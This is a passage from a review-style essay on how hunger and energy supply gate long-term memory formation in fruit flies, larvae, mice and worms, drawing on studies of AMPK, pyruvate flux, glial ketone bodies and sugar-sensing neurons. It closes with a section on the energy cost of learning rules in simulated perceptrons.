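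Plaçais and Preat also found that starved flies did better after a single lesson, but they attributed the improvement to ARM and saw it at every length of fast they tried. Hirano and Saitoe saw no improvement after fasts of 20 to 24 hours. Differences in feeding after the lesson may explain the disagreement, but the two papers alone aren't enough to tell.

The LTM of a mildly hungry fly also depends on different proteins. LTM formed after a fast and LTM formed after spaced training both require the gene switch CREB, but CREB needs a partner protein called CRTC after a fast and one called CBP after spaced training. Hirano and colleagues found that the fasting kind requires CREB only in the mushroom body, while the spaced-training kind also requires it in a separate pair of neurons called DAL. When they gave fed flies a permanently active form of CRTC in the mushroom body, a single lesson produced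 LTM without a fast. Fasting normally activates CRTC by lowering insulin signalling, through which cells respond to a recent meal.

Fasted flies also remember something different from fed flies given spaced training. *Spaced Training Forms Complementary Long-Term Memories of Opposite Valence in Drosophila* confirmed that flies fasted for 12 to 16 hours remember a single training session the next day. They avoided the odour paired with shock but had not learned that the other odour was safe. In fed flies given spaced training, the memory that the other odour was safe was the only part left after four days.

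This makes the Paris result harder to interpret, because Plaçais and Preat used the standard two-odour test, which cannot separate these parts of the memory. Starving flies may mainly stop forming the memory of which smell is safe, while still using ARM to avoid the dangerous one.

Hirano and Saitoe suggest why memory should improve with a short fast and worsen with a long one. A fly without food must search for more, which is risky, so it benefits from remembering dangers even though the memory uses energy. Hungry flies also walk more, which uses energy too but can lead them to food. But a fly close to death should care less about danger and take whatever food it can find. On this account, the starving fly stops forming LTM because the memory would make it too cautious, and any energy saved is a secondary benefit.

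The last part of this explanation does not fit the Paris flies well. They still avoided the shocked odour well the next day, when their situation was most desperate. A fly that needed to ignore danger would do better to lose ARM, yet starvation improved it. Hirano and Saitoe's explanation is also flexible enough to fit almost any result. Fed flies fail to form LTM after one lesson because this saves energy, hungry flies form it because it is worth the energy, and starving flies fail again because it isn't useful. Each step is plausible, but the explanation came after the experiments. Such an explanation becomes testable only when a model predicts the level of hunger at which the fly should switch.

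*Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases in Drosophila larvae* reports that larvae given extra energy before training formed a longer-lasting, protein-dependent memory, even when the training was less intensive. More energy and more insulin signalling favoured this kind of memory in larvae, whereas less insulin signalling favoured it in Hirano's adult flies. Larvae spend most of their time eating, so insulin may well signal something different about their prospects than it does in adults.

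### Hungry flies remember food

Hunger does not suppress costly memories in general, since flies normally need to be hungry to remember where they found food. Hirano and Saitoe found that this memory depends on CRTC, as does the memory of a shock after a short fast.

Plaçais and Preat explain the exception by pointing out that a fly learning about sugar has usually just eaten some, so it has the energy to form the memory. Other experiments support this explanation. *Remembering Components of Food in Drosophila* describes flies trained with arabinose or xylose, two sweet-tasting sugars that flies can't use. These flies formed only short-term memories unless the experimenters added sorbitol, which is tasteless but contains energy. It is a separate question whether the sugar matters as fuel or as a sign that fuel has arrived.

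Being well fed can even prevent flies from forming lasting memories of reward. *Sweet Taste and Nutrient Value Subdivide Rewarding Dopaminergic Neurons in Drosophila* reports experiments in which researchers replaced the sugar with artificial activation of reward neurons. In well-fed flies, activating three of four groups of these neurons left no long-term memory. Activating the fourth group left a strong memory that survived a week of unlimited food, perhaps because some of its neurons represent rewards other than food. The flies had ample energy, so a shortage can't explain the missing memories.

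Berger, Fraatz and colleagues (2024) examined the flies' energy reserves in *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply into the formation of food-related memories*. Flies store sugar as glycogen, mainly in their muscles and in the fat body, an organ with many of the liver's functions. Male flies that had fasted for 16 hours remembered an odour paired with sugar two minutes later but not six hours later. Those that had fasted for 40 hours still remembered it at six hours. The longer fast also made the memory sturdier, since chilling the flies two hours after training erased it in the 16-hour group but not in the 40-hour group.

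A long fast changes many things besides glycogen, so Berger and colleagues also altered glycogen directly. They reduced the enzyme that makes it and kept the fast at 16 hours. Flies with less glycogen in their muscles remembered the sugar better. Reducing glycogen in the fat body alone made no difference, but raising it in both places made memory worse. The size of the reserve can therefore affect learning even when the time since the last meal is the same. A smaller reserve strengthened the memory, which is the opposite of what happens to aversive LTM in starving flies.

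These glycogen experiments tested memory only two minutes after training, so they provide little evidence about memories that take a lot of energy to form. Other flies in the same study provide more. Mutants that can't make octopamine, a chemical messenger similar to noradrenaline, carry more glycogen than normal flies. After a 16-hour fast, they seemed to have learned nothing two minutes after training, but a memory had appeared by six hours and was still there at 24. Normal flies also remembered at six hours if, just after training, they swallowed a drug that blocks octopamine's receptors. Octopamine therefore seems to suppress lasting memories of food in flies that could otherwise form them.

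Laboratories report different baselines for how long flies remember. Okray and Waddell report that a two-minute lesson with sugar is enough to form LTM that lasts for days, while the normal flies in Berger's experiments forgot within hours. Using only young males may have made a difference. Any finding that hungry flies do or don't form LTM is specific to the strain, fast and lesson tested.

### Fuel from fat

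The aversive memory that a starving fly does keep also needs fuel. Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022), in *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory under starvation*, traced the source of that fuel. Ketone bodies are small molecules that some cells make from fat and others can burn instead of sugar. In starving mammals, the liver makes most of the brain's ketone bodies.

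Silva and colleagues starved flies from 16 hours before massed training until the test a day later. Reducing an enzyme that Kenyon cells need to burn ketone bodies badly impaired the starving flies' memory. Fed flies with the same change remembered normally after either massed or spaced training. The starving flies could still smell the odours and react to shocks, so the deficit was in memory.

The ketone bodies come from the cortex glia, which hold droplets of fat. A lipase breaks the fat down, the mitochondria take in the resulting fatty acids, and other enzymes turn them into ketone bodies. One transporter protein then moves the ketone bodies out of the glia, and another moves them into the neurons. Reducing an enzyme at any of three points on this route impaired memory only in starving flies. It also left the glia with larger fat droplets, as expected if the glia were no longer using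 the fat.

Starving flies also needed ketone bodies from the glia to remember spaced training the next day. Under starvation, both kinds of training therefore lead to memories that depend on the same fuel supply, which agrees with Plaçais and Preat's finding that spaced training no longer produces LTM. Like ARM in fed flies, this memory forms without new protein, but it differs in needing ketone bodies. Silva and colleagues named it ketone body-dependent associative memory.

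A starving fly therefore draws on its stored fat to remember. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it gives up memory to save energy, unless the memory it keeps takes much less energy than the one it gives up. It probably does, since massed training did not measurably shorten flies' lives in the 2005 study. But Silva and colleagues did not measure how much fat the glia used or whether flies without this memory lived longer.

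Silva and colleagues also found that the glia need AMPK to supply the ketone bodies. AMPK is an enzyme that becomes active when ATP runs low, and it generally makes cells produce more energy and use less. In starving flies, it increased production of two of the proteins that release and process the fat. AMPK therefore helps these flies remember, but in the mammalian hippocampus it can impair memory.

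### The energy sensor in the hippocampus

In *Metabolic Regulation of Neuronal Plasticity by the Energy Sensor AMPK* (2010), Potter, O'Riordan and colleagues treated some slices of mouse hippocampus with 2DG, a sugar-like molecule that interferes with glycolysis. 2DG cut ATP by about half and made AMPK two to three times as active. The researchers then stimulated the slices with one of two patterns that normally produce late-phase LTP.

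The synapses strengthened as much as usual at first. After about an hour, the treated slices began to lose this gain, and by three hours they had only 10% or 30% of the gain in untreated slices, depending on the pattern of stimulation. Starvation has a similar effect in flies, which keep the kind of memory that needs no new protein but lose the kind that does. The likely link is mTOR, an enzyme complex that promotes protein synthesis. AMPK inhibits mTOR, and in slices treated with 2DG, stimulation no longer activated proteins that mTOR controls.

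Two other drugs that activate AMPK, including the diabetes medicine metformin, also weakened the late phase but did not affect ordinary transmission across the synapses. Metformin had this effect only if it was present during the stimulation, not if the researchers washed it out just before or added it five minutes after. If AMPK controls whether a lasting change forms, it seems to do so within minutes of the stimulation.

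Adding a drug that inhibits AMPK let slices treated with 2DG keep their potentiation, although 2DG was presumably still interfering with their supply of ATP. The slices must therefore have had enough energy to strengthen their synapses, and AMPK, the energy sensor, had prevented it. Inhibiting AMPK in untreated slices also raised LTP above its normal level, which suggests that AMPK always restrains it slightly.

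Potter and colleagues cite an experiment by Dash and colleagues that extends this to living animals. Injecting an AMPK activator into the hippocampus of rats impaired their long-term memory, while injecting glucose reduced AMPK activity and improved their memory of a location in a water maze. None of these animals was starving, so the experiments show that mammals have a mechanism that could stop them forming memories that take a lot of energy when energy is short, but not that a food shortage triggers it.

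### Mice on short rations

Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of adult male mice so that the animals fell to 85% of their normal weight over two to three weeks. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording, so that the results would reflect a long shortage and not momentary hunger.

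Neurons in the visual cortex of these mice used 29% less ATP on the currents that excite them, because each AMPA receptor let through less current when it opened. The neurons became easier to excite, so they still fired as often as before. But they also became noisier, and each responded to lines across a range of angles about a third wider than normal. In a water maze where the mice had to swim towards one striped pattern and away from another, underfed mice did as well as other mice when the angles of the stripes differed by 10 degrees, but worse when they differed by 7.5.

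This is the clearest evidence that a mammal's brain saves energy when food is scarce, but it doesn't show that the brain saves energy on memory. The underfed mice used less energy for signalling at existing synapses, and they saw less precisely. They learned the maze task as well as the other mice did.

The effect depended on leptin, a hormone that fat tissue releases in proportion to its mass. Leptin was low in the underfed males, and ten days of extra leptin restored the precision of their neurons while they were still underfed. A follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024), found much weaker effects in females. Females needed more severe food restriction to lose the same 15% of their weight, and even then their leptin fell by only 28%, compared with 72% in males. The cortex used 24% less ATP in underfed males.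 The 12% reduction in females was not statistically significant, though a small saving remains possible.

In the follow-up, the active form of AMPK was almost three times as abundant in the visual cortex of underfed males as in that of well-fed males. A real food shortage can therefore activate the sensor in a mouse's brain, which Potter's slices could not show. Together, the two findings don't establish that underfed male mice form fewer lasting memories, because the active AMPK was in the visual cortex, Potter's experiments were on the hippocampus, and the underfed mice in the 2022 study learned their task normally.

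### Hunger as a help to learning

Several experiments suggest that hunger can make animals learn faster. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Hungry for Knowledge*, exposed the worm *C. elegans* to diacetyl, a smell it likes, in a dish without food. Worms normally took two hours to learn to avoid the smell, but those that had already gone hungry for an hour took only one hour. Their aversion was about as strong as that of worms exposed for the full two hours, and it faded at about the same rate. An hour of hunger after the exposure did not help.

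Similarly, mice that spent a day without food in a cage smelling of diacetyl learned to avoid the smell only if they had already fasted for two days. Two days of fasting also helped them learn to like the smell when it came with food. Noradrenaline levels in their blood rose during the fast, and a drug that blocks one class of noradrenaline receptors reduced the benefit to learning.

Part of the improvement in the aversive task may have come from the punishment, which was a lack of food and so presumably more unpleasant for an animal that was already hungry. The experiments also didn't test whether the memories needed new protein, so hungry mice might have formed more of a type of memory that doesn't need it and takes less energy, as starving flies do. Even so, these mice had gone without food for far longer than the flies that lost LTM, and this improved their learning.

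*Fasting enhances extinction retention and prevents the return of fear in humans* reports that a short fast helped people retain a different kind of learning, called extinction, in which a person who has learned to fear a signal learns that it no longer predicts anything bad. People with higher blood levels of ghrelin, a hormone that rises with hunger, showed less fear when the researchers later tested whether it had returned. Extinction forms a new memory that competes with the old one, so a general shutdown of memory during hunger should have weakened it. But missing a few meals does not bring a healthy adult close to starvation.

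It is well established that adult flies shut down LTM when they learn about a shock after about a day without food and then get nothing to eat. In National Geographic's *Starving Flies Must Shut Down Long-Term Memories or Die*, Preat said the same was "very likely" in mammals, because evolution has conserved the basic mechanisms of the brain. The work on AMPK gives this some support, but a conserved enzyme can do different jobs in different animals, and even in flies AMPK helps sustain memory during starvation. A direct test would need mice close to the limit of their reserves, a lesson that brings them no food, and a check on whether the memory depends on new protein. Mammals can still learn under milder hunger, since neuroscientists routinely restrict the food of laboratory mice to motivate them in experiments.

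## Is energy a fuel for memory or a signal that permits it?

A starving fly might stop forming long-term memory (LTM) because its neurons lack the energy to do the work, or because a control system detects that food is short and stops them before their energy runs out. Similarly, a phone can't take a photograph when its battery is flat, but its software may disable the flash to save power while a fifth of the charge remains.

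Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by giving an unfed animal a false signal that energy is plentiful. This should restore the memory if a signal is blocking it, but will not help if the neurons lack fuel.

Some studies of energy scarcity suggest that energy acts as a signal that permits memory. Plaçais and Preat made starving flies form long-term memories by activating a few dopamine neurons, and Potter and colleagues preserved late-phase LTP in slices short of ATP by inhibiting the energy sensor AMPK. Neither experiment added fuel, so the cells must already have had enough to form the memories or maintain LTP. Silva and colleagues also found that glia keep supplying neurons with ketone bodies when flies starve.

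However, fuel and signal are harder to separate in a neuron than in a phone. When a neuron burns fuel faster, its chemistry changes, and that change could itself start forming a lasting memory. The signal would then be energy flux, the rate at which the cell consumes fuel.

### Twice as much sugar

Plaçais and colleagues proposed this in 2017 after noticing how much flies eat after learning. They gave well-fed flies a dyed sugar solution for an hour after training and measured the dye in their bodies. Flies given spaced training consumed twice as much as flies given the same odours and shocks unpaired. Massed training did not change intake. In a second test, single flies drank sugar solution from a fine glass tube, with water freely available. Intake was again doubled, but only in the first four hours.

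The trained flies drank no more than the controls when the dyed liquid contained no sugar, so they weren't thirsty. They were also no more active, crossing a light beam in their tubes about as often as the controls over four hours. This counts against extra walking as an explanation for the large amount of energy that flies seem to lose after spaced training.

Flies with *crammer* or *debra* mutations, which impair LTM, also ate more after spaced training. The extra eating must therefore start at an early step that these mutants still carry out, and it does not depend on completing the memory. This weakens the explanation that flies eat more to replace energy they spent on the memory. It also makes it harder to defend Girard and colleagues' estimate of how much energy a memory takes, which they based on the extra sugar. Plaçais and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the flies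 use the extra food for.

### Measuring how fast a neuron burns pyruvate

To look inside the mushroom body, the researchers gave its neurons a fluorescent protein that reports the level of pyruvate. The level alone says little about flux, just as the water level in a basin says little about how fast water is running through it. If $P$ is the amount of pyruvate in the cell, $S$ the rate at which it arrives and $J$ the rate at which mitochondria burn it, then

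$$\frac{dP}{dt} = S - J$$

In a steady state, $S$ and $J$ are equal and $P$ does not change. Sodium azide, a poison, stops the mitochondria from consuming pyruvate, so $J$ drops to zero and pyruvate accumulates at the rate $S$. That rate equals the value of $J$ before the poison. A steeper rise in pyruvate therefore means the mitochondria had been consuming it faster.

The method has a flaw, because cells respond to azide by speeding up glycolysis, which makes more pyruvate and raises $S$. The researchers checked for this effect by tracking glucose with a second fluorescent protein. Azide did speed up glucose use, but by about the same amount in trained and control flies, so this effect could not explain a difference between them.

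Between half an hour and three hours after training, pyruvate accumulated faster in flies that had spaced training than in flies that had massed or unpaired training. After massed training, the rate was the same as in flies that had learned nothing. The rate did not increase in two other groups of brain cells, so the whole brain had not simply become more active.

### From dopamine to mitochondria

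The increase depends on the MP1 dopamine neurons, whose rhythm after spaced training allows LTM to form. Plaçais and colleagues impaired LTM by blocking the output of these neurons for three hours after spaced training. They also found that, in untrained flies, activating a small set of dopamine neurons that included MP1 sped up the mushroom body's pyruvate consumption within minutes.

Kenyon cells detect dopamine with several receptors. One of them, dDA1, conveys the shock itself, and flies need it for every kind of aversive memory. MP1 still raised pyruvate use in Kenyon cells when dDA1 was reduced. Flies with less of another receptor, DAMB, in their Kenyon cells remembered massed training normally but had poor LTM. In these flies, neither MP1 nor spaced training raised the cells' pyruvate use, and the flies did not eat extra sugar after spaced training.

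The rate at which neurons burn fuel therefore doesn't depend only on how much fuel the animal has. The untrained flies were neither short of food nor newly fed, and their neurons burned more fuel because dopamine had reached them. Dopamine may still only increase the supply of fuel to the processes that form the memory.

### Two lessons instead of five

Pyruvate enters the mitochondria's main energy-producing reactions through an enzyme complex called pyruvate dehydrogenase, or PDH. The enzyme PDK switches PDH off by attaching a phosphate group to it, and the enzyme PDP switches it back on by removing the group. Plaçais and colleagues could increase the flow of pyruvate into these reactions by reducing PDK in the Kenyon cells of adult flies, or decrease it by reducing PDP.

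With less PDH or PDP, the neurons burned pyruvate more slowly, and the flies had poorer memory a day after spaced training but normal memory after massed training. Long-term memory therefore needs the higher flux, as expected if flux only supplies energy.

Reducing PDK, by contrast, raised the flux. Flies normally need at least five spaced lessons to form LTM, but these flies got only two. A day later, they remembered better than controls, and cycloheximide removed the advantage, which means it came from LTM. Activating MP1 for short periods during two-lesson training also improved memory. After the full five lessons, however, reducing PDK did not improve memory. The researchers compare the flux to a gate because raising it further does not help once it is high enough for LTM to form.

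They conclude that the increased flux is sufficient for LTM, but it is sufficient only in the sense that it can replace the last three of five lessons. The flies still had to experience the odour and the shock together twice, with a rest in between. When flies with less PDK had five massed lessons, without rests, their scores were no higher than usual. Scores alone can't exclude LTM, since anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM) can produce a similar score, but the result gives no evidence that a higher flux can replace the rests.

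The timing of the PDK reduction was also imprecise. To reduce PDK, the researchers kept the flies warm for two or three days before training, so the neurons were burning pyruvate faster long before the first session. They could time the activation of MP1 much more precisely, but the dopamine it releases may affect a neuron in ways other than raising its fuel use.

A more basic difficulty is that the case for a signal depends on Plaçais and colleagues' inference that if the flux only supported LTM, raising it would not make LTM easier to form. This is true only if the neurons already have all the energy they need after two lessons, and they may not. Mitochondria running at their normal rate might be unable to supply enough ATP to build a lasting memory, and it might take five lessons to speed them up. The fuel explanation would then predict the same results, because reducing PDK would remove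 a shortage after two lessons but do nothing after five, when the shortage would already be gone.

### Letting calcium linger

In *Mitochondrial Ca2+ efflux controls neuronal metabolism and long-term memory across species*, Vishwanath, Comyn and colleagues (2026) later raised the flux by another route and extended the finding to mice. They used the mechanism by which neurons match their energy supply to their activity. When a neuron fires, calcium enters its mitochondria and activates several enzymes, including the PDP that switches PDH on. A transporter called Letm1 then moves the calcium back out. With less Letm1, calcium stays longer and the mitochondria keep running fast after the neuron has stopped firing.

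In cultured rat neurons, reducing Letm1 by about 70% made calcium leave the axons' mitochondria roughly three times more slowly. After ten days of spontaneous firing, these neurons' synapses had twice the normal ATP concentration (2.64 millimolar instead of 1.32). The difference disappeared when a drug stopped the neurons from firing or when the researchers also reduced PDP.

Vishwanath and colleagues then gave flies a single lesson pairing an odour with a shock, which normal flies forget within a day. Flies with less Letm1 in one group of Kenyon cells still avoided the odour after 24 hours. Three hours after the lesson, they had remembered it no better than other flies, so the change made the memory last longer without improving learning. Their neurons were by then burning pyruvate about 75% faster than those of similar flies given unpaired training, although the extra calcium had gone.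 The researchers suggest that PDH, once switched on by calcium, stays on until PDK switches it off, so a lesson lasting seconds can alter metabolism for hours. Reducing PDP as well abolished the improvement in memory.

In mice, the researchers used a virus to reduce Letm1 in the hippocampus by about 80%. The mice drank water with one odour and then received an injection that made them feel sick. The next day they drank water with a different odour and received a harmless injection. Both normal and altered mice avoided the first odour a day later. Ten days after that test, only the altered mice still avoided it.

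These animals had not gone hungry, so their neurons can evidently form more durable memories than they normally do, even when food is plentiful. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that evolution has kept this limit because forming memories uses energy, and because an odour that accompanies something unpleasant only once may have done so by chance.

The mouse result is promising but rests on eight animals in each group (p = 0.03). The hippocampus had also lacked Letm1 for weeks before the test. Cultured neurons with less Letm1 grew more but smaller synapses, so the hippocampus may have had different synapses as well as a faster metabolism when the mice learned. In the flies, the researchers classified memories as LTM by their age and do not report testing whether those memories required new protein.

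The rat neurons had more ATP than they were using, which makes a simple shortage of ATP a less likely explanation for the effect. Vishwanath and colleagues doubt that ATP and pyruvate alone account for the better memory, and mention acetylation as an alternative. PDH turns pyruvate into acetyl-CoA, which supplies the acetyl groups that cells attach to various proteins, including some that package DNA and help control which genes are active. A neuron that burned more pyruvate might therefore use acetyl-CoA to switch on genes needed for memory, regardless of what it did with the ATP.

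If a product of pyruvate matters more than the ATP, that might also explain why Pavlowsky and colleagues saw no rise in ATP use after spaced training.

Evidence also suggests that neurons' fuel supply can be limited. *Diverting glial glycolytic flux towards neurons* describes a stress hormone that acts after a fly learns to expect danger. It briefly stops glia from using pyruvate to build their own molecules, which leaves more for neurons to burn. If glia and neurons compete for pyruvate, a hormone can help memory by changing which cells get the fuel, and the result would support both the fuel and the signal explanations.

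### False hunger

The clearest evidence that energy acts as a signal comes from neurons that detect sugar. In *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory*, Francés, Comyn and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in the fly's brain that respond to fructose, which appears in the body after a fly eats carbohydrates. These neurons respond to a meal when the fly is hungry, prompting it to eat more, but inhibition keeps them silent when it is well fed.

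Spaced training with shocks temporarily lifts the inhibition, even though the fly is full and the training doesn't involve food. The fly then eats more sugar, and its fructose-sensing neurons respond. This leads to the release of the hormone thyrostimulin, which triggers the consolidation of long-term memory. Hungry flies use the same hormone when they learn to associate an odour with sugar.

*When learning makes the Brain Hungry*, an account by ESPCI Paris, where the researchers work, calls this state "false hunger". Flies that had no food at the right time after training formed weaker long-term memories, but artificially activating the fructose-sensing neurons restored them. According to OKDiario's *Neuroscientists discovered that some memories are consolidated* (2026), a news report on the study, sucrose or glucose also restored memory in unfed flies, but coconut oil did not.

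Oil contains more energy per gram than sugar, so its failure suggests that the flies lacked something besides energy. But a fly may digest oil slowly, and after spaced training, mushroom body neurons burn pyruvate, which cells make more readily from sugar than from fat. The artificial activation is much stronger evidence because those flies formed LTM without eating after training, so they already had enough fuel and lacked only the signal that normally follows a meal. However, they had eaten freely before training, so the result doesn't show that a fly can form LTM without energy reserves.

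In 2017 the doubled sugar intake looked like a consequence of the mushroom body's higher energy use. With this discovery, it appears to be one of the steps in forming the memory.

This complicates the two-lesson experiment. Plaçais and colleagues found that reducing PDK in the mushroom body made even untrained flies eat much more sugar. If sugar after a lesson helps to consolidate LTM, and two lessons are enough to activate the fructose-sensing neurons, the trained flies with reduced PDK might have remembered better partly because they ate more. Repeating the experiment with the same fixed amount of food for every fly would show whether the flux improves memory independently of how much the flies eat.

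False hunger may also explain why Hirano and Saitoe's mildly hungry flies formed long-term memory after one lesson only if they had food afterwards. Hunger would already have made their fructose-sensing neurons responsive, and the meal would have activated them. This explanation does not account for why a longer fast removed the benefit.

The starving flies of Plaçais and Preat are harder to explain. They had only water after training, and lacking the sugar that normally triggers consolidation could be part of why they failed to form LTM. Yet activating their dopamine neurons restored LTM without any food, though such strong artificial activation may bypass the need for sugar. A sugar meal just before training also restored LTM. This is easier to explain, because five spaced lessons take only about an hour and a quarter, so sugar from the meal could still have been circulating when they ended.

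Signals of food can also affect memories of reward. In *Immediate perception of a reward is distinct from the reward's long-term salience*, researchers used light to activate neurons that carry a fructose receptor while flies smelled an odour. The flies formed an associative memory without receiving any sugar. Activating the same neurons with heat did not produce a memory, so when an artificial signal fails, it may only mean that the imitation was poor.

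*Consolidation of Sleep-Dependent Appetitive Memory Is Mediated by a Sweet-Sensing Circuit* describes a similar effect of taste. Starved flies can normally consolidate a memory of food without sleeping. When researchers activated these flies' sweet-taste neurons, six hours without sleep after training impaired the memory. The activation supplied no calories, but it changed how the flies consolidated the memory.

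### Sugar and insulin in larvae

*Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases* came closest to testing fuel and signal separately. Researchers in Konstanz and Göttingen taught fly larvae three times, without rests, to associate an odour with strong salt. Some larvae had spent the hour before training on sugar and others on tap water.

Both groups remembered equally well just after training, but they had formed different kinds of memory. Chilling erased the memory in the sugar-fed larvae but not in the others. The sugar-fed larvae still remembered after five hours, and by then their memory depended entirely on newly made protein. It also depended on CREB, as long-term memory does in adult flies.

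The researchers then altered the insulin receptors in the Kenyon cells. When the receptors worked poorly, larvae that had eaten sugar formed the cold-resistant memory usually seen in larvae that had not. When the receptors were permanently active, larvae that had eaten no sugar formed a memory that chilling erased. In both cases, the type of memory depended more on insulin signalling than on whether the larvae had eaten sugar.

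The researchers tested only whether memory in the larvae with permanently active receptors resisted cold, so it may not have been the protein-dependent kind. Insulin also regulates how cells use sugar, so changing its receptor may have altered the neurons' fuel supply along with the signal.

The type of food mattered too. Neither an hour of yeast nor a day of high-calorie food changed the kind of memory the larvae formed. The researchers infer that larvae have a fast mechanism that detects sugar specifically, rather than one that adds up all the calories they have eaten.

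Larvae form a lasting memory after eating sugar, though they may have little use for one because metamorphosis rebuilds their brains. If the mechanism evolved to limit memory to occasions when it is worth the energy, it does so crudely in larvae.

### Reserves, flux or the last meal

Most of these results suggest that the gate on aversive LTM responds more to recent sugar intake than to the size of energy reserves. An hour of sugar changed the larvae's memory, but a day of rich food, which should have increased their reserves, did not. Well-fed adult flies had reserves, yet they formed weaker LTM if they missed a meal after training. One sugar meal restored LTM in flies that had starved for 21 hours, although it probably did not refill their reserves.

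Flux is better understood as a step in opening the gate than as a signal of how much energy the fly has, since dopamine can raise it in an untrained fly whatever the fly has just eaten. Hunger can act before that step by quieting MP1, and a lack of sugar after training can interfere with consolidation through the fructose-sensing neurons. How flux and thyrostimulin affect each other is less clear.

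Energy reserves influence memory through hormones and other messengers. *A feast of memories*, an eLife summary of research on octopamine, explains that this molecule helps information about available resources shape flies' memories of a meal. Berger and colleagues found that flies with less glycogen stored in their muscles remembered sugar better. In *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila*, starving flies had better immediate memory of a shock, and the improvement required AKH, the fly's counterpart of the hormone glucagon. None of these findings shows that a low reserve by itself prevents long-term memory.

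The second premise of the argument linking learning to mind therefore needs rewording. The premise is that the state of an animal's energy reserve regulates its learning, but in flies the regulation seems to depend largely on signs that usually accompany a full or empty reserve. These signs can be wrong. Spaced training produces a form of hunger in a full fly, and activating dopamine neurons makes a starving fly form a memory that shortens its life. Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity can allow for this, because any organism has to detect its own condition through some sign. But if information about energy is what permits a memory, a machine could use the same kind of information without burning sugar.

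### One laboratory's evidence

Much of the evidence on long-term memory (LTM) and energy in adult flies comes from a single laboratory, led by Thomas Preat and Pierre-Yves Plaçais at ESPCI Paris. It reported the shutdown of LTM in starving flies, the doubled sugar intake, the rise in pyruvate use, the supply of fuel from glia and the role of the fructose-sensing neurons. Preat and Plaçais also co-wrote the Letm1 study, but other institutions took part and the mouse experiments were done in Barcelona.

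The laboratory has reached similar conclusions by altering PDK, MP1 and Letm1, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but a problem with a shared method could still affect every result. For example, the laboratory keeps flies at 18 °C between training and testing because this gives reliable scores a day later, but that temperature also slows the flies' metabolism. The experimenters in the 2017 study knew which group each fly belonged to, whereas those who tested the mice did not know the animals' groups.

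The larval study, which was independent, also found that sugar can determine which kind of memory forms. But it did not measure flux, it used a different life stage and a different punishment, and it followed the memory for only five hours. No comparable independent test supports the claim that a higher flux lets adult flies form long-term memory after two lessons. Another laboratory could test this claim by raising the flux only after the second lesson, controlling how much sugar each fly eats, and checking whether the memory requires new protein.

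## Learning rules that keep the cost of synaptic change low

An animal benefits if it can form the same memories with less energy, whether energy acts on memory as a fuel or as a signal. Mark van Rossum and his colleagues at the University of Nottingham have looked for ways to do this in simulated neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that represents the strength of a synapse. A learning rule is a formula for changing the weights after each example. Nobody has measured how much energy it takes to change a weight, so the researchers had to assume a figure in order to compare the energy use of different rules.

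### Two prices for a change

The general formula that van Rossum and Pache use is

$$M_\alpha = \sum_{i,t} |\Delta w_i(t)|^{\alpha}$$

where $\Delta w_i(t)$ is the change in weight $i$ at step $t$, and the sum covers every weight and every step. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives $M_1$, the total size of all the changes. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the formula gives $M_0$, which simply counts the changes.

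Suppose a weight goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.6, then to 0.7. Its $M_1$ energy is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and its $M_0$ energy is 3. Going straight from 0.5 to 0.7 would have used 0.2 under $M_1$ and 1 under $M_0$.

$M_1$ would be about right if most of the energy went into making proteins, since a larger change needs more of them. $M_0$ would be better if most of it went into marking a synapse for change, which might take the same energy however large the change. Karbowski's low estimate of the energy used for protein synthesis weakens the case for $M_1$. His models of memory raise a problem for both measures, because the strength of a memory and the energy its synapses use generally follow different courses over time in them, so the energy used may not vary with the change in weight at all.

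Both measures treat each synapse's energy use as independent of its neighbours'. Two synapses that strengthen together might share some of the work and need less energy, or compete for materials and need more. Van Rossum and Pache say even the direction of this effect is unknown. They also leave out the energy used for signalling and replay.

Experimenters can measure some of the energy supply. In *Synapses drive local mitochondrial ATP synthesis to fuel plasticity*, Del Valle Batalla (2025) describes a preprint by Ghosh and colleagues, who found that synaptic activity causes a quick and lasting rise in ATP in dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions on which many synapses sit. Nearby mitochondria supply this ATP. But these measurements don't show how much ATP a given change in synaptic strength uses. In their review *Energetically efficient learning in neuronal networks*, Pache and van Rossum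 (2023) acknowledge that no accurate model of the energy used in learning exists, although precise ones exist for spikes and synaptic transmission.

The learning rate that looks most efficient can depend on the measure. $M_0$ is lowest at a medium learning rate, which finishes training in the fewest steps. $M_1$ is lowest at slow rates, which keep the weights from overshooting and having to move back. So unless we know how much energy synaptic changes actually use, we can't tell whether an animal that learns in small steps is saving energy or wasting it.

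### Why learning wastes energy

Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, applied $M_1$ to the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts patterns into two classes according to whether the sum of its weighted inputs is above or below a threshold. After a wrong answer, every weight moves by one fixed step in the direction that helps correct it. The patterns and their classes in these simulations were random, so the perceptron had to memorise them all.

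A step that corrects one pattern often partly undoes a step that corrected another, so the weights move almost at random towards a solution. Each step uses energy, whether it strengthens or weakens the synapse. After $K$ steps of size $\eta$, a weight has travelled a total distance of $K\eta$, but a random walk ends on average only about $\eta\sqrt{2K/\pi}$ from where it began.

Storing more patterns makes this worse. A perceptron with $N$ synapses can learn at most about $2N$ random patterns. As the number of patterns $P$ approaches that limit, fewer combinations of weights classify them all correctly, and the search takes longer. Li and van Rossum found that $K$ is about $2P/(2-P/N)^2$, so the energy used, compared with the minimum for moving the weights straight to their final values, is

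$$\frac{M_1}{M_{\min}} = \frac{\sqrt{\pi P}}{2-P/N}$$

With 1,000 synapses and 1,000 patterns, the perceptron uses about 56 times the minimum energy. With 1,900 patterns, the formula gives about 770 times the minimum. Li and van Rossum report about 900, probably because the weights in their simulations ended up somewhat closer to their starting points than they would in a random walk.

A learner could reach the minimum energy only by knowing the final weights in advance, so the minimum is an unfair standard in that respect. Comparing actual energy use with it still shows how much energy goes into changes that later ones cancel. This could matter in real brains, since Li and van Rossum cite evidence that neurons in the cerebellum and cortex work close to their maximum capacity.

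### Saving changes until they are worth keeping

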